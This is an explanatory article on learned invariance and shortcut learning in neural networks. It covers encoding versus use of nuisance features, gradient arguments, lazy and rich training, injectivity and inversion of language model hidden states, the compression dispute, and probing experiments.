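# Features a network should ignore but still encodes: learned invariance and shortcut learning

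## What it means for a network to ignore a feature

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. It takes an input, such as the pixels of a photograph or the coordinates of the atoms in a molecule, and passes it through a series of layers to produce an output, such as the name of the object in the photograph or the energy of the molecule. Each layer turns the list of numbers it receives into a new list, called the layer's activations. The layers between the input and the output are called hidden layers. Training adjusts the weights until the outputs match the correct answers, called labels, on a set of examples.

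Many properties of an input, called nuisance features, have no bearing on its label. A cow is a cow whether it stands on grass or on a beach, and rotating a molecule does not change its energy. People who build networks tend to assume that the trained network ignores nuisance features, and they usually call it "invariant" to rotation, for example, or to background. Kvinge, Emerson and colleagues (2022) point out in *In What Ways Are Deep Neural Networks Invariant* that the meaning of "invariant" depends strongly on the context. It helps to distinguish the invariance the designer assumes (expected invariance) from the invariance measured in the trained network (learned invariance).

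It also helps to separate three questions: whether a hidden layer still carries the feature, whether the output changes when the feature changes, and whether the network relies on the feature to compute its output. The answers can differ, even in a network with only two hidden units.

### Invariance of the label, the output and the representation

Let x be an input and g a transformation, such as "rotate by 90 degrees" or "reverse the sign", so that gx is the transformed input. Let y(x) be the correct label, f(x) the network's output and h(x) the activations of one hidden layer. Three different statements then go by the name of invariance:

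- y(gx) = y(x). The label does not change. This is a fact about the task, and it holds or fails whether or not anyone trains a network.
- f(gx) = f(x). The output does not change. This is output invariance.
- h(gx) = h(x). The hidden activations do not change. This is representation invariance.

Each statement must hold for every input x and every g in some set of transformations. The set usually forms a group, which means that applying two members in a row is the same as applying some single member, one member leaves every input unchanged, and every member has an inverse that undoes it. An input's orbit is the set of all versions of it that the group produces. For example, the orbit of a photograph under rotation is the photograph at every angle. An invariant function has the same value for every input in an orbit.

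Sometimes a network's output should change in step with its input. If a photograph turns by 90 degrees, the box an object detector draws around a dog should turn too. This is called equivariance, which Kvinge and colleagues write as f(gx) = gf(x), where the g on the right acts on outputs. Invariance is the special case in which g does nothing to the output.

Representation invariance implies output invariance. The readout r is the part of the network after the hidden layer, so f(x) = r(h(x)). If h(gx) = h(x), then f(gx) = r(h(gx)) = r(h(x)) = f(x). The reverse does not follow, because r can map different activations to the same output. Kvinge and colleagues prove both results and add that the implication requires exact invariance. For example, if h(gx) and h(x) differ by 0.01 in one unit, a readout weight of 100 on that unit changes the output by 1.

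### A network that computes the absolute value

One example is the task of computing |x|, the size of a number without its sign. The label is y(x) = |x|, the transformation reverses the sign, and the orbit of 3 is the pair 3 and −3. A network can compute |x| with two hidden units, h1 = max(x, 0) and h2 = max(−x, 0). The first unit equals x when x is positive and zero otherwise, while the second equals −x when x is negative and zero otherwise. The readout is a weighted sum of the two units.

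| Input | (h1, h2) | Output with weights (1, 1) | Output with weights (1, 0.8) | h1 − h2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | (3, 0) | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| −3 | (0, 3) | 3 | 2.4 | −3 |

With readout weights (1, 1), the output is invariant to the sign of x. Reversing the sign swaps the two hidden units, so the hidden layer is equivariant, but the equally weighted sum stays the same. The hidden layer still encodes the sign, since subtracting one unit from the other gives x exactly.

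With weights (1, 0.8) the hidden layer is the same as before, yet the sign reaches the output. For any pair of weights (w1, w2) the output works out as

f(x) = ½(w1 + w2)|x| + ½(w1 − w2)x.

The second term is the leak, and it vanishes only when the two readout weights are equal. The network's output invariance therefore depends on that exact equality, and any later change to one of the weights can undo it.

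The pair of units comes from *Understanding and Improving Convolutional Neural Networks via Concatenated Rectified Linear Units* (Shang, Sohn and colleagues, 2016), which proposed the activation scheme after examining AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012. The paper reports that filters in AlexNet's first layer tend to come in opposite pairs, one for each sign of the same pattern, and that the pairing fades in deeper layers. It also tested units that output |x|, which discards the sign. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, the sign-discarding network had an average error of 37.24%, against 36.20% for a sign-keeping network with half as many weights. The sign of a filter's response therefore evidently helps somewhat in telling photographs apart. Whether a feature is a nuisance always depends on the label, and when the label is |x|, the sign of x is useless by definition.

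A network can produce an invariant output in several ways, which differ in what the hidden layer still encodes. Canonicalisation replaces every input with one standard member of its orbit before the network receives it; here, that means feeding in 3 whenever the input is −3. *Interpretable Discovery of One-parameter Subgroups* (2025) describes a layer that does this for continuous families of transformations, excluding some degenerate inputs that have no well-defined standard form. An architecture can also remove the feature at a chosen layer. *Structure is in the zoom* (2026) compares a plain network for handwritten digits with one that has built-in rotation invariance. Differences between rotations account for 8.8% of the variance of the activations at the plain network's deepest layer, and 0.05% in the other network's invariant layers.

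Data augmentation means training on transformed copies of the inputs, with the labels unchanged or, if the aim is equivariance, transformed to match. Suppose every training input for the |x| network is positive. Then h2 is zero on every example, so its readout weight has no effect on the training error, and 0.8 fits as well as 1. Adding the input −3 with the label 3 makes 1 the only weight that fits, but it doesn't change h1 − h2.

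Output invariance is useful only if the network is also accurate, because a network can achieve invariance trivially. For example, readout weights of (0, 0) make the output 0 for every input. Untrained image networks behave similarly. Kvinge and colleagues found that these networks give nearly the same output for all rotations of an image, even though their hidden features vary a good deal, and attributed this to a general insensitivity to the input.

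### Encoded and used

A feature is encoded in a hidden layer if some decoder can recover it from the layer's activations. To test this, researchers train a probe, a small model that learns to predict the feature from the activations of the trained network, whose weights stay frozen. *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016) introduced linear probes, which compute a weighted sum of the activations. In the |x| network, the linear probe h1 − h2 recovers the sign of x without error.

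Requiring only that some decoder can recover a feature is a loose standard, and *Encoding, Decodability, and Use* (2026) divides it into encoding and decodability. A layer encodes a feature if knowing the layer's activations reduces uncertainty about the feature at all, meaning that the two share some mutual information. Decodability is relative to a family of probes and a tolerance for error, so a feature that no linear probe can recover may still be decodable by a more flexible one. A failed probe is therefore weaker evidence that the feature is absent than it seems. A successful probe can also mislead, because a flexible probe can memorise its training examples. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) reviews controls for this, including a comparison with the same probe trained on a randomised network.

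The hidden layer must contain any information about a feature that the output reveals. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) explains that the network computes the output from the hidden state, and no computation can add information about the input that the state lacks. The output can lose information, and it can also depend on a feature without revealing it. With weights (1, 0.8), an output of 2.4 may come from an input of −3 or 2.4, so the output doesn't reveal the input's sign, even though the sign helped determine it.

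A network uses a feature if changing the feature inside the network changes the output. We can test this by intervening on the activations, which for the |x| network can be done by hand. *Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations* (Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues, 2026) describes how to shift the activations along a probe's direction until the probe's reading reaches the desired value. Here the probe's direction is (1, −1) and the reading should go from 3 to −3. Dividing the required change, −6, by the direction's squared length, 2, gives −3, so we add −3 times (1, −1) to the activations. This changes (3, 0) to (0, 3), exactly the activations that the input −3 would have produced. With readout weights (1, 1), the output stays at 3, so the network ignores the sign. With (1, 0.8), the output falls to 2.4, so that network uses the sign, although both networks encode it equally well.

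Bhardwaj and colleagues applied the method to a robot-control model called π0.5. A linear probe on an early layer predicted how much of a task remained with an R² of 0.95 (1 would be perfect), but pushing the activations along the probe's direction did not move the robot's actions towards those of a later stage. This rules out only one direction at one layer, so the model may well track progress in some other way.

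A network can also use a feature to produce an output that does not depend on that feature. For example, another network could compute |x| by finding the sign s, which is 1 or −1, and multiplying x by it. Its output is invariant to the sign, since both 3 and −3 give 3. But if someone reverses s inside the network while leaving x alone, the output becomes −3. Testing only inputs and outputs would never reveal that the network uses the sign. This is the main reason to treat "does the output change?" and "does the network use the feature?" as separate questions.

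### Why anyone expects invariance

The expectation that y(gx) = y(x) can come from two different sources, one much more reliable than the other.

Two inputs can describe the same object. An eigenvector of a matrix gives a direction that the matrix stretches or shrinks without turning, and v and −v give the same direction. Multiplying the whole state vector of a quantum system by a complex number of length one changes its global phase but doesn't affect any measurement. The same molecule has different coordinates depending on where someone puts the axes. Villar, Hogg and colleagues (2023), in *Towards fully covariant machine learning*, call symmetries of this kind passive. They come from a choice in how to write the data down, so they are exact and true by definition.

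An active symmetry is a claim about the world. Villar and colleagues give the example of a protein, which certainly folds the same way whatever coordinate system describes it. That it also folds the same way after someone physically turns it is an empirical finding, which relies on the Earth's gravity having no effect on folding. The two symmetries can look identical in the equations, and they are easy to confuse when the data omit a relevant vector. A passive rotation has to turn every relevant vector, including gravity. Villar and colleagues show this with a simulated double pendulum on springs. They gave a rotation-respecting model the positions and momenta, along with one unknown vector to fit, and the fitted vector ended up within 0.00016 radians of the true direction of gravity. A designer who assumed that the pendulum's motion was invariant to rotating the pendulum alone would have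 been wrong about y.

In other cases the two inputs are different things, such as a cow on a beach and a cow on grass, chest X-rays from two hospitals, or patients of different races. The expectation then rests on the designer's causal judgement that the background, hospital or race *should not* matter to the answer. There may also be no g to write down. Kvinge and colleagues note that changes of background have no known symmetry group.

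Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021) offer another definition in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*. Let Z be the feature that should not matter, and let X(z) be the input as it would have been had Z taken the value z, with everything else the same. A predictor f is counterfactually invariant to Z if f(X(z)) = f(X(z′)) for all values z and z′. This definition has the same form as output invariance, but it replaces the transformation g with an imagined change in the world. It is hard to check because nobody observes both X(z) and X(z′) for the same case. For example, a data set contains a patient's scan from one hospital, but not the scan that another hospital would have made of the same patient on the same day.

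Ordinary data allow only an indirect check, which depends on the direction of causation. If the label shapes the input, as a reviewer's star rating shapes the text of the review, then a counterfactually invariant predictor's outputs must be independent of Z among cases with the same label. If the input shapes the label, and Z and the label are associated only through a common cause, the outputs must be independent of Z overall. The two conditions generally conflict, so applying the wrong one can discard useful information. Veitch and colleagues stress that satisfying even the right one does not prove invariance.

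The definition also doesn't specify what belongs in Z. For example, a model that predicts star ratings may change its prediction when the text names a romance actor instead of a comedy actor. Whether that is a fault depends on what the ratings are for. Veitch and colleagues call this "a problem-specific judgement", and two competent analysts can disagree about it.

### Spurious correlations and shortcuts

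A feature that should not matter can still be informative. *Informativeness and Invariance* (2022) gives the example of restaurant reviews in which pizza tends to get praise and sushi complaints. Swapping the dish would not change the reviewer's sentiment, but the word "pizza" still predicts a good review. This is a spurious correlation, meaning an association between a nuisance feature and the label that holds in the training data but may not hold in use. Veitch and colleagues use the term for a model's dependence on the feature, but here it refers only to the data. Such associations arise when the feature and the label share a common cause, or when data collection selects for certain combinations of the two. For example, if a data set includes only films with at least 100 reviews, and only excellent horror films get that many, genre will predict quality in that data set whether or not horror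 films are better in general.

A shortcut is a decision rule that relies on a spurious correlation and fails when the correlation breaks. The term "shortcut learning" comes from *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020), which grouped together problems that researchers had been discussing as dataset bias, covariate shift or the Clever Hans effect. The last is named after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to cues from its questioners. Researchers still use the older names too.

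Their simplest example is a small network that learns to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars are always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network scores well on new pictures with the same arrangement but does no better than guessing when the positions change, because it has learned the shapes' positions rather than their appearance. At least three rules fit the original data: go by shape, go by position, or count white pixels, since the moons are smaller. Testing on pictures like the original ones cannot show which rule the network learned. Geirhos and colleagues concede that which rule counts as the intended one is "in the eye of the beholder", so this too depends on the judgement about causes. In their medical example, a network that appeared to detect pneumonia in X-rays had similarly learned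 to recognise the hospital, partly from a metal token visible on the scans, and combined that with how common pneumonia was there.

Suppose the size of x in the |x| network is a rough measurement of how ill a patient is, and its sign records which of two hospitals took the measurement. If the second hospital's patients were mostly mild cases in the training data, discounting its measurements reduces the average error, and readout weights of (1, 0.8) may fit better than (1, 1). This is a shortcut, and it will understate the illness of severe cases once the second hospital starts to admit them. The same weights would not be a shortcut if the sign were an arbitrary eigenvector sign, unrelated to the label, and the training data had merely lacked negative inputs. In that case, adding copies of the training examples with reversed signs would fix the error. The matching remedy for the hospitals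 would be to train on measurements of the same patient at both, which the data set does not contain.

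## Why training leaves irrelevant information in place

Training reduces a loss, a number that measures how far the network's outputs are from the labels. The usual losses depend only on the outputs, so a hidden layer can encode any amount of irrelevant information without raising the loss, as long as the readout keeps that information from affecting the outputs.

### The gradient of a nuisance input

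Let the network be f(x) = a·Wx. The matrix W turns the input into the hidden activations, and the readout adds these up with the weights a. Split the input into a useful part u and a single nuisance number z, which has mean zero and variance σ² and is independent of both u and the label y. W then splits into a matrix U that multiplies u and a vector w that multiplies z:

h = Uu + zw

f(x) = a·Uu + (a·w)z

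The squared loss is half the average of (f(x) − y)². When we expand the square, the cross term averages to zero, because z has mean zero and is independent of everything else. This leaves

L = ½E[(a·Uu − y)²] + ½σ²(a·w)²,

where E is the average over the data. The nuisance input affects the loss only through a·w, the weight with which z reaches the output. Gradient descent repeatedly moves the weights a small step in the direction that lowers the loss fastest. With step size η, the step for w is

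w ← w − ησ²(a·w)a.

If the readout a stays fixed, training changes w only along a and leaves the part of w at right angles to a unchanged. Each step multiplies a·w by 1 − ησ²|a|², so with small enough steps a·w shrinks to zero and w stops moving.

For example, take a = (1, 1), a starting value of w = (0.9, 0.1) and ησ² = 0.1:

| Step | w | a·w | w1 − w2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0.9, 0.1) | 1 | 0.8 |
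| 1 | (0.8, 0) | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| 2 | (0.72, −0.08) | 0.64 | 0.8 |
| 10 | (0.45, −0.35) | 0.11 | 0.8 |
| Limit | (0.4, −0.4) | 0 | 0.8 |

Suppose the relevant input u is a single number that feeds two hidden units with a weight of 0.5 each. After training, the units' activations are 0.5u + 0.4z and 0.5u − 0.4z, where z is the nuisance. The output is their sum, which equals u because the z terms cancel. Their difference is 0.8z, so a linear probe recovers z without error.

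Wider layers can retain more irrelevant information. With one output and 100 hidden units, the loss constrains one direction out of 100, and a randomly chosen w keeps on average 99% of its squared length. The same principle applies to deeper networks. Karkada (2024), in *The lazy (NTK) and rich (μP) regimes*, derives the training signal for a three-layer linear network and shows that it reaches each hidden layer only through the weights of the layers after it. A direction that the later layers ignore therefore receives no correction. In networks with ReLU units, such as the |x| network of the previous section, units output zero for negative inputs, so the set of active units varies between examples. Training then reaches more directions, but the signal still arrives only through the later layers.

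The result depends on z being independent of the label. If z helps predict the label in the training data, gradient descent drives a·w towards a non-zero value instead, and the retained feature can become a shortcut, especially if it is simple.

### Weight decay and the size of the initial weights

Weight decay is a common addition to training that shrinks every weight slightly at each step. With decay strength λ, the step for w becomes

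w ← (1 − ηλ)w − ησ²(a·w)a.

With weight decay, the part of w at right angles to a shrinks too. If ηλ = 0.001, the leftover (0.4, −0.4) halves about every 700 steps, and less than 0.01% of it remains after 10,000 steps. But weight decay can remove only what the output does not need. The |x| network, for instance, needs both of its hidden units to compute the right answer, and together they reveal the sign of x, so no amount of weight decay can remove the sign from that layer without making the output wrong.

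The size of the initial weights also affects how strongly the hidden layer encodes the nuisance. If w starts 100 times smaller, at (0.009, 0.001), it ends at (0.004, −0.004). The weights on the useful input still grow until the output is right, but the hidden layer carries the nuisance at a hundredth of its former strength. A probe could still recover it from noiseless activations, but a little noise would hide it.

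In practice the readout trains as well, so the network can also reach a·w = 0 by turning a away from w. A conservation law limits how large w can be when this happens. If a linear network trains in very small steps, the matrix D = WWᵀ − aaᵀ keeps its initial value. Dominé, Anguita and colleagues (2024), in *From Lazy to Rich*, use a special case of this law to solve the training of two-layer linear networks exactly. Once a·w = 0, the law gives wᵀDw = |Wᵀw|². The right-hand side is at least |w|⁴ because w is one of the columns of W, so |w|² can't exceed the largest eigenvalue of D. Making all the initial weights ten times smaller makes D a hundred times smaller, which lowers the upper limit on |w| by a factor of ten.

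### Lazy and rich training

Researchers call the two extremes the lazy and rich regimes. Large initial weights produce the lazy regime, in which the hidden layer barely changes during training and the network learns mostly by adjusting its readout. Small initial weights produce the rich regime, in which the hidden layer changes a great deal and the task shapes it. *Continual task learning in natural and artificial agents* (Flesch, Saxe and Summerfield, 2022) illustrates the difference with a network that must detect when exactly one of two inputs is on. After rich training, the hidden units' weights point towards the four possible input patterns. After lazy training, they point in arbitrary directions, much as they did at the start, and the readout has learned to solve the task using those hidden units.

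Output scale, like initial weight size, affects how rich training is. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) explains that scaling down a network's output pushes it towards the rich regime. Karkada treats richness as a continuous scale, so most real networks should fall between the extremes.

In *Orthogonal representations for robust context-dependent task performance in brains and neural networks*, Flesch, Juechems and colleagues (2022) tested what happens to irrelevant input dimensions. Their network received an image of a blurred blob and a cue for one of two tasks. It had to report the blob's horizontal position in task A and its vertical position in task B, so the other position was irrelevant in each task. The researchers varied the scale of the initial weights from 0.01 to 3.0.

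With an initial weight scale of 3.0 (the lazy networks), the hidden layer kept the full grid of blob positions in both tasks, including the irrelevant position. With a scale of 0.01 (the rich networks), it varied with the relevant position and only weakly with the other. The lazy networks learned up to ten times faster, but the rich ones coped better with noise in the input. Flesch and colleagues describe the irrelevant dimension as attenuated, which is what the linear calculation predicts for small initial weights. The comparison is imperfect because each position matters in one of the two tasks. The network therefore has to take in both positions and suppress one according to the cue, whereas it could drop a true nuisance feature altogether.

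A single network can combine the two regimes. Dominé and colleagues found that layers with small initial weights come to reflect the task, while layers with large ones do not, so the ratio between the layers' initial weights matters as well as their overall size. Their exact results hold for linear networks under restrictive assumptions about the inputs and starting weights, and the researchers do not expect all of these results to carry over to non-linear networks.

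Richness also affects outputs. Tong and Pehlevan (2025), in *Learning richness modulates equality reasoning in neural networks*, trained networks to decide whether two random vectors were the same, a task in which the vectors' length is irrelevant. Rich networks were equally accurate at every length and, according to the theory, need only about five distinct training vectors to reach near-perfect accuracy. For lazy networks, the number needed may grow with the square of the length. Rich networks also handled larger images better than lazy ones when comparing two patterns or shapes. On pairs of photographs from CIFAR-100, however, the richest network did worst, which Tong and Pehlevan suggest may be due to overfitting.

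These tests measured accuracy, so they show that rich networks' outputs depend less on an irrelevant property, but not whether the hidden layers still encode it. The two regimes are also a coarse summary of what hidden layers learn. *Feature Learning beyond the Lazy-Rich Dichotomy* (2025) argues that representations change in more varied ways than a single scale can capture.

### Layers can lose information but need not

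Each layer computes its activations from the previous layer's activations and nothing else. The data-processing inequality states the consequence. If Z is a feature of the input, and T1 and T2 are the activations of two successive layers, then

I(Z; T2) ≤ I(Z; T1),

where I is mutual information, the amount by which knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. Information about Z that one layer loses is therefore gone from all later layers, unless a connection carries it around the layer that lost it.

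The two sides of the inequality are equal whenever the step between the layers is reversible. The |x| network, for example, keeps the sign of x in its two hidden units and loses it only when it adds them. A linear layer with random weights and as many units as inputs is reversible with probability one. So the inequality allows a network to discard a nuisance feature layer by layer, but it gives no reason to expect that the network will.

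It also doesn't cover how easy the information is to read. A linear probe can do better on a later layer than on an earlier one, because the later layer may hold the same information in a simpler form.

### Language models that keep the whole prompt

Decoder-only transformers, the architecture of most large language models, almost never lose information about their input. Such a model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position it computes a hidden state, a long list of numbers that depends on the tokens up to that point, and it predicts the next token from the last hidden state. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proves that the map from prompts to last hidden states is almost surely injective, meaning that any two different prompts produce different last hidden states. "Almost surely" means with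 probability one over the random choice of initial weights.

The theorem relies on four main assumptions:

- The vocabulary and the maximum prompt length are finite.
- Every component of the model is real-analytic, a strong form of smoothness. The common activation functions GELU and tanh qualify, but ReLU, which has a corner at zero, does not.
- The initial weights come from a continuous distribution, such as a Gaussian.
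- Training consists of a finite number of gradient-descent steps, with step sizes between 0 and 1.

The proof treats the distance between two prompts' hidden states as a function of the model's weights. This function is real-analytic, so it is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set with no volume, as a curve on a sheet of paper has no area. It is not zero everywhere, because some weights give the prompts different states. For example, an attention head can copy information about the first token where the prompts differ to the last position. Random initial weights therefore have zero probability of making the two states equal. There are only finitely many pairs of prompts, so the probability that any pair shares a state is also zero.

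Training preserves the result because a gradient step is a real-analytic map. Almost everywhere, it stretches or bends the space of weights without flattening a region with volume into one without, so it cannot move typical weights onto the exceptional set. The small linear network likewise loses z completely only if w starts exactly parallel to a, which has probability zero for random weights.

Someone can still deliberately build a model with collisions, for instance by giving two tokens identical embeddings (the lists of numbers that represent tokens at the model's input). Rounding the weights to a few possible values also breaks the theorem's assumptions.

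Nikolaou and colleagues also searched for collisions in existing models. They took 100,000 prompts, compared about 5 billion pairs of hidden states, and found none closer than their threshold for a collision, 0.000001. In Llama-3.1-8B, the smallest distance was 0.001 in the first layer and 0.62 in the last. In a second test, they took the ten prompts with the closest hidden states and added every possible next token to each. This gave more than 343 billion pairs per model, and none collided. Rounding the weights to four or eight bits produced no collisions either. These searches cover a tiny fraction of all possible prompts, so they support the theorem but could not prove it on their own.

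#### Recovering the text

If every prompt leaves a distinct hidden state, it should be possible to recover the text from the states. Nikolaou and colleagues do this with an algorithm called SIPIT, which needs the model's weights and the hidden states at every position of one layer. It tries candidates for the first token until one reproduces the first hidden state, then keeps that token and moves to the next position. With T positions and V tokens in the vocabulary, this takes at most T × V trials, and the algorithm uses gradients to try likely candidates first. SIPIT recovered 100 prompts of 20 tokens from GPT-2 small, an early language model, without error. It averaged 28 seconds per prompt, compared with over an hour when candidates were tried in random order. The theorem implies that the last hidden state alone also determines the prompt, but recovering the prompt from that state alone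 is a harder problem that SIPIT doesn't solve.

Słowikowski and Majewski (2026), in *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States*, attacked the same model with a slower method whose errors are easier to study. At each position, it adjusts an artificial embedding by gradient descent until the model produces the right hidden state, then finds the nearest real tokens. It recovered 66.9% of ten-token prompts exactly with up to 1,000 steps and 2,000 candidate tokens per position, and 97.5% with up to 2,000 steps and 10,000 candidates. Słowikowski and Majewski credit the longer list of candidates for the improvement, but the extra steps probably contributed too, since another of their tests reached about 84% with 2,000 steps and the shorter list.

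Injectivity guarantees that every token affects the representation, but not that all tokens are equally easy to recover. Most of the errors involved common words such as "the", "and" and "of", whose embeddings lie close together. Names, technical terms and digits were much easier to recover.

#### What injectivity leaves open

These models encode every feature of the prompt in the last hidden state, if "encode" is used loosely to mean any reduction in uncertainty about the feature. They almost never have exact representation invariance there, and even two prompts that differ only by an extra space produce different states. For these models, it is therefore more informative to ask how strongly a nuisance feature is present and how easily a decoder can read it than whether it is present at all.

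Nikolaou and colleagues conclude that when a probe fails, it is not because the information is missing. This is right for exact hidden states, but a linear probe only applies a linear map to the hidden state, while SIPIT can run the model itself on thousands of guesses. That kind of search may recover a feature that no simple decoder, including the model's own later layers, can recover.

Real computers also store numbers with limited precision. The theorem guarantees that two states differ but gives no minimum distance between them, so rounding could in principle make them identical. SIPIT is guaranteed to tolerate errors in the hidden states only if they are smaller than half the distance between the closest candidates. A nuisance feature that shifts the hidden state by less than the rounding error is lost in practice.

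The injectivity theorem holds even for an untrained model with random weights, so a feature's presence in the hidden state can't be evidence that the model relies on it.

### The dispute over compression

According to one influential theory, training does remove irrelevant information. In information bottleneck theory, an ideal representation T keeps the information in the input X about the label Y and discards the rest, so that I(T; Y) is high and I(X; T) is low. Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby, in *Opening the Black Box of Deep Neural Networks via Information* (2017), claimed that ordinary training moves towards this ideal in two phases, which *Why & When Deep Learning Works* (2017) summarises as a fast reduction of the error followed by a slow compression of the representation. According to the theory, the network succeeds on new data because of this compression.

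Saxe and colleagues objected in 2018 that ReLU networks trained on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, showed no compression phase, as *Layer-wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) recounts. *A Generalized Information Bottleneck Theory of Deep Learning* (2025) notes that ReLU networks without such a phase still did well on new data, which counts against the idea that good performance requires compression. In 2019, Gabrié and colleagues reported that ReLU networks can compress when the input contains information irrelevant to the task, so the activation function alone does not determine whether a network compresses.

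A deeper problem is that the compression measured in earlier studies may not reflect a fall in I(X; T). Nothnagel and Geiger (2026), in *Information Plane Analysis of Binary Neural Networks*, explain that I(X; T) is infinite if the input is continuous and the network has real-valued activations and no randomness. It therefore can't fall during training. For a language model that satisfies the injectivity theorem, I(X; T) is finite but equals the full uncertainty about the prompt before and after training. The falling curves in earlier studies often came from sorting activations into bins and counting how many bins they occupied. That count falls when activations cluster together, even if they all remain distinct. With tanh units, whose outputs level off at −1 and 1, larger weights push many activations into the outermost bins and produce apparent compression.

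Nothnagel and Geiger avoided the problem by training networks whose hidden units output only 0 or 1, which made the information finite and, in small enough layers, measurable. They trained 375 such networks on four data sets and compared each layer's information at the end of training with its highest value. In a large majority of experiments, the information had fallen by at least 25%. Weight decay often strengthened the effect, though less clearly on two of the data sets. In one network trained on MNIST, a layer's activations had almost collapsed to ten patterns, apparently one for each digit. A related effect in ordinary classifiers is called neural collapse. In another network, the last hidden layer first lost information and then regained nearly all that the layer before it held.

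This is good evidence that training can remove information from a hidden layer. But removing it was not consistently associated with better performance on new data, and the relationship varied with the task, architecture and amount of weight decay. The networks were also small and unusual. With 10,000 test images, the method gives reliable estimates only for layers of up to about ten units, far narrower than those of any modern model.

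Recent work has largely given up the claim that compression is universal. *Information flow in multilayer perceptrons* (2025) predicts that some irrelevant information will survive in any practical network, and *What do your logits know?* (2026) notes that training is not guaranteed to reach the ideal bottleneck. *A Generalized Information Bottleneck Theory of Deep Learning* instead proposes a new measure of compression and reports clear compression phases in cases where the standard measure shows none.

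*Learning is Forgetting* (2026) describes the training of large language models as lossy compression. This need not contradict the injectivity theorem, because lossy compression allows some error. Training can bring the hidden states of two prompts so close together that no decoder with realistic precision could tell them apart, even though the states are never identical.

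## What probes recover from hidden layers

Probes directly measure how easily a simple decoder can read a particular feature, which the injectivity theorem leaves open. The most useful experiments control whether the feature could help the network with its task. Two experiments from 2020 established the basic finding on networks that are small by today's standards. Later work, up to October 2026, examines how much of the input hidden layers preserve and what a probe's score means.

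### Shape, texture and colour

Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, generated 100,000 images, 100 for every combination of ten shapes, ten textures and ten colours. They trained networks to classify the images by one of these features, the target. The other two were nuisance features, which varied independently of the label. Each training set contained 3,430 images with seven values of each feature, so random guessing would be 14.3% accurate. The validation images included unseen values of the nuisance features. For example, a network trained on colour had to recognise red on unfamiliar shapes.

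Hermann and Lampinen used AlexNet and ResNet-50, a deeper image classifier. Both begin with convolutional layers, which apply the same small filters at every position in the image. AlexNet then has two fully connected hidden layers, in which every unit receives all the previous layer's activations. Hermann and Lampinen narrowed these to 29 units each. They froze each trained network and fitted linear probes for all three features at several of the later layers, then did the same with untrained networks with random weights.

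Probes can recover features even from untrained networks. They decoded colour perfectly from the last convolutional layer of an untrained AlexNet, and decoded shape and texture above chance. A second set of images showed large letters made up of small copies of another letter. From the same untrained layer, probes identified the large letter and the small letter each more than 60% of the time, compared with 4.3% for guessing. A high probe score in a trained network is therefore evidence that training added the feature only if it beats the score in an untrained one.

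Training made the target feature easier to decode, except where it was already perfectly decodable. It made the other two features harder to decode, but decoding accuracy for them stayed above chance. They were most decodable from AlexNet's last convolutional layer and less decodable from the fully connected layers. Decodability also declined with depth in the untrained network, so training cannot be the only cause.

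This suppression is stronger than the simple linear calculation predicts, because in that calculation the weights that the readout ignores never change. Hermann and Lampinen trained these networks with weight decay, which may be one reason for the difference, but they did not vary it, so its contribution is unknown.

They also trained networks on images in which two features both predicted the label perfectly. For example, if every triangle is red and every red shape is a triangle, a network can identify triangles by shape or by colour. After training, one feature was always much easier to decode than the other. Colour was easier to decode than shape, and shape was easier than texture, the same order as in the untrained networks. The less decodable feature was sometimes harder to decode than before training, even though it predicted the label perfectly, so low decodability doesn't show that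 a feature was useless for the task.

In another variant, the target predicted the label perfectly and a second feature matched the label only some of the time. The second feature's decodability hardly changed as the match rate rose from 10%, which is chance for ten values, to 80%. It exceeded the untrained level only at 90%, and then only slightly. A probe on these networks would have shown little sign of a moderate correlation in the training data.

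### Linguistic properties that cannot help

Researchers who study language models have often trained a network on a task, decoded a property such as tense from its hidden layers, and concluded that the network relies on that property. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) tested that conclusion in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, using natural language inference, a task in which a network classifies whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither.

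They took a large data set for this task and kept only the 69,652 training pairs in which both main verbs were in the past tense. A network trained on these pairs cannot use tense to tell the three answers apart, because tense never varies. They built similar sets in which every subject, or every direct object, was singular. For comparison, they trained the same networks on equally large random samples of the full data. The table gives the probes' accuracy for a network that reads each sentence in both directions and averages its hidden states.

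| Property | Property varies in training | Property constant in training | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tense of the main verb | 82.9% | 82.8% | 50% |
| Number of the subject | 79.5% | 78.8% | 50% |
| Number of the object | 76.1% | 75.5% | 50% |

Three other networks gave similar results, and the constant property never cost the probe more than 2.7 percentage points.

Much of the information came from the word embeddings, which had already been trained on other text. When Ravichander and colleagues started from random embeddings, the probe's accuracy for tense fell from 82.5% to 61.4% in a network trained on the full data. That was still above chance, and once again, holding tense constant made almost no difference. Anyone who probes a pretrained model after further training faces the same ambiguity, because the model may have encoded the property before that training.

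In the linear calculation, however, a nuisance input that never varies has σ² = 0, so its weights receive no gradient. Training therefore does not push the network to use the input or to suppress it.

Ravichander and colleagues also ran a synthetic experiment that avoids this problem. The inputs were pairs of strings made of the letters a and b, and the network had to decide whether both strings began with the same letter. In one version, they inserted the letter c into a random half of the strings. A probe could still tell well above chance whether a string contained a c, although the c was noise. Shrinking the hidden layer from 600 units towards 10 lowered the probe's accuracy but left the network's accuracy on the task about the same. This fits the earlier argument that wider layers have more room for irrelevant information.

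Both experiments give reason to doubt that a probe's success means the network relies on the property. They don't show that the network ignores it, since only intervening on the activations could establish that.

### What the probe contributes

The probe for tense had a hidden layer of 200 units, so it may have computed some of the answer itself. This concern is greatest for large language models, because if the last hidden state determines the whole prompt, a powerful enough probe could in principle recover any property of the text, including properties the model did nothing to make accessible.

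John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed control tasks in 2019 to measure how much a probe memorises. A control task replaces the real labels with random ones, for example by giving each word a fixed random label. These labels are unrelated to what the network learned, so a probe can match them only by memorising. A credible probe does much better on the real labels than on the random ones.

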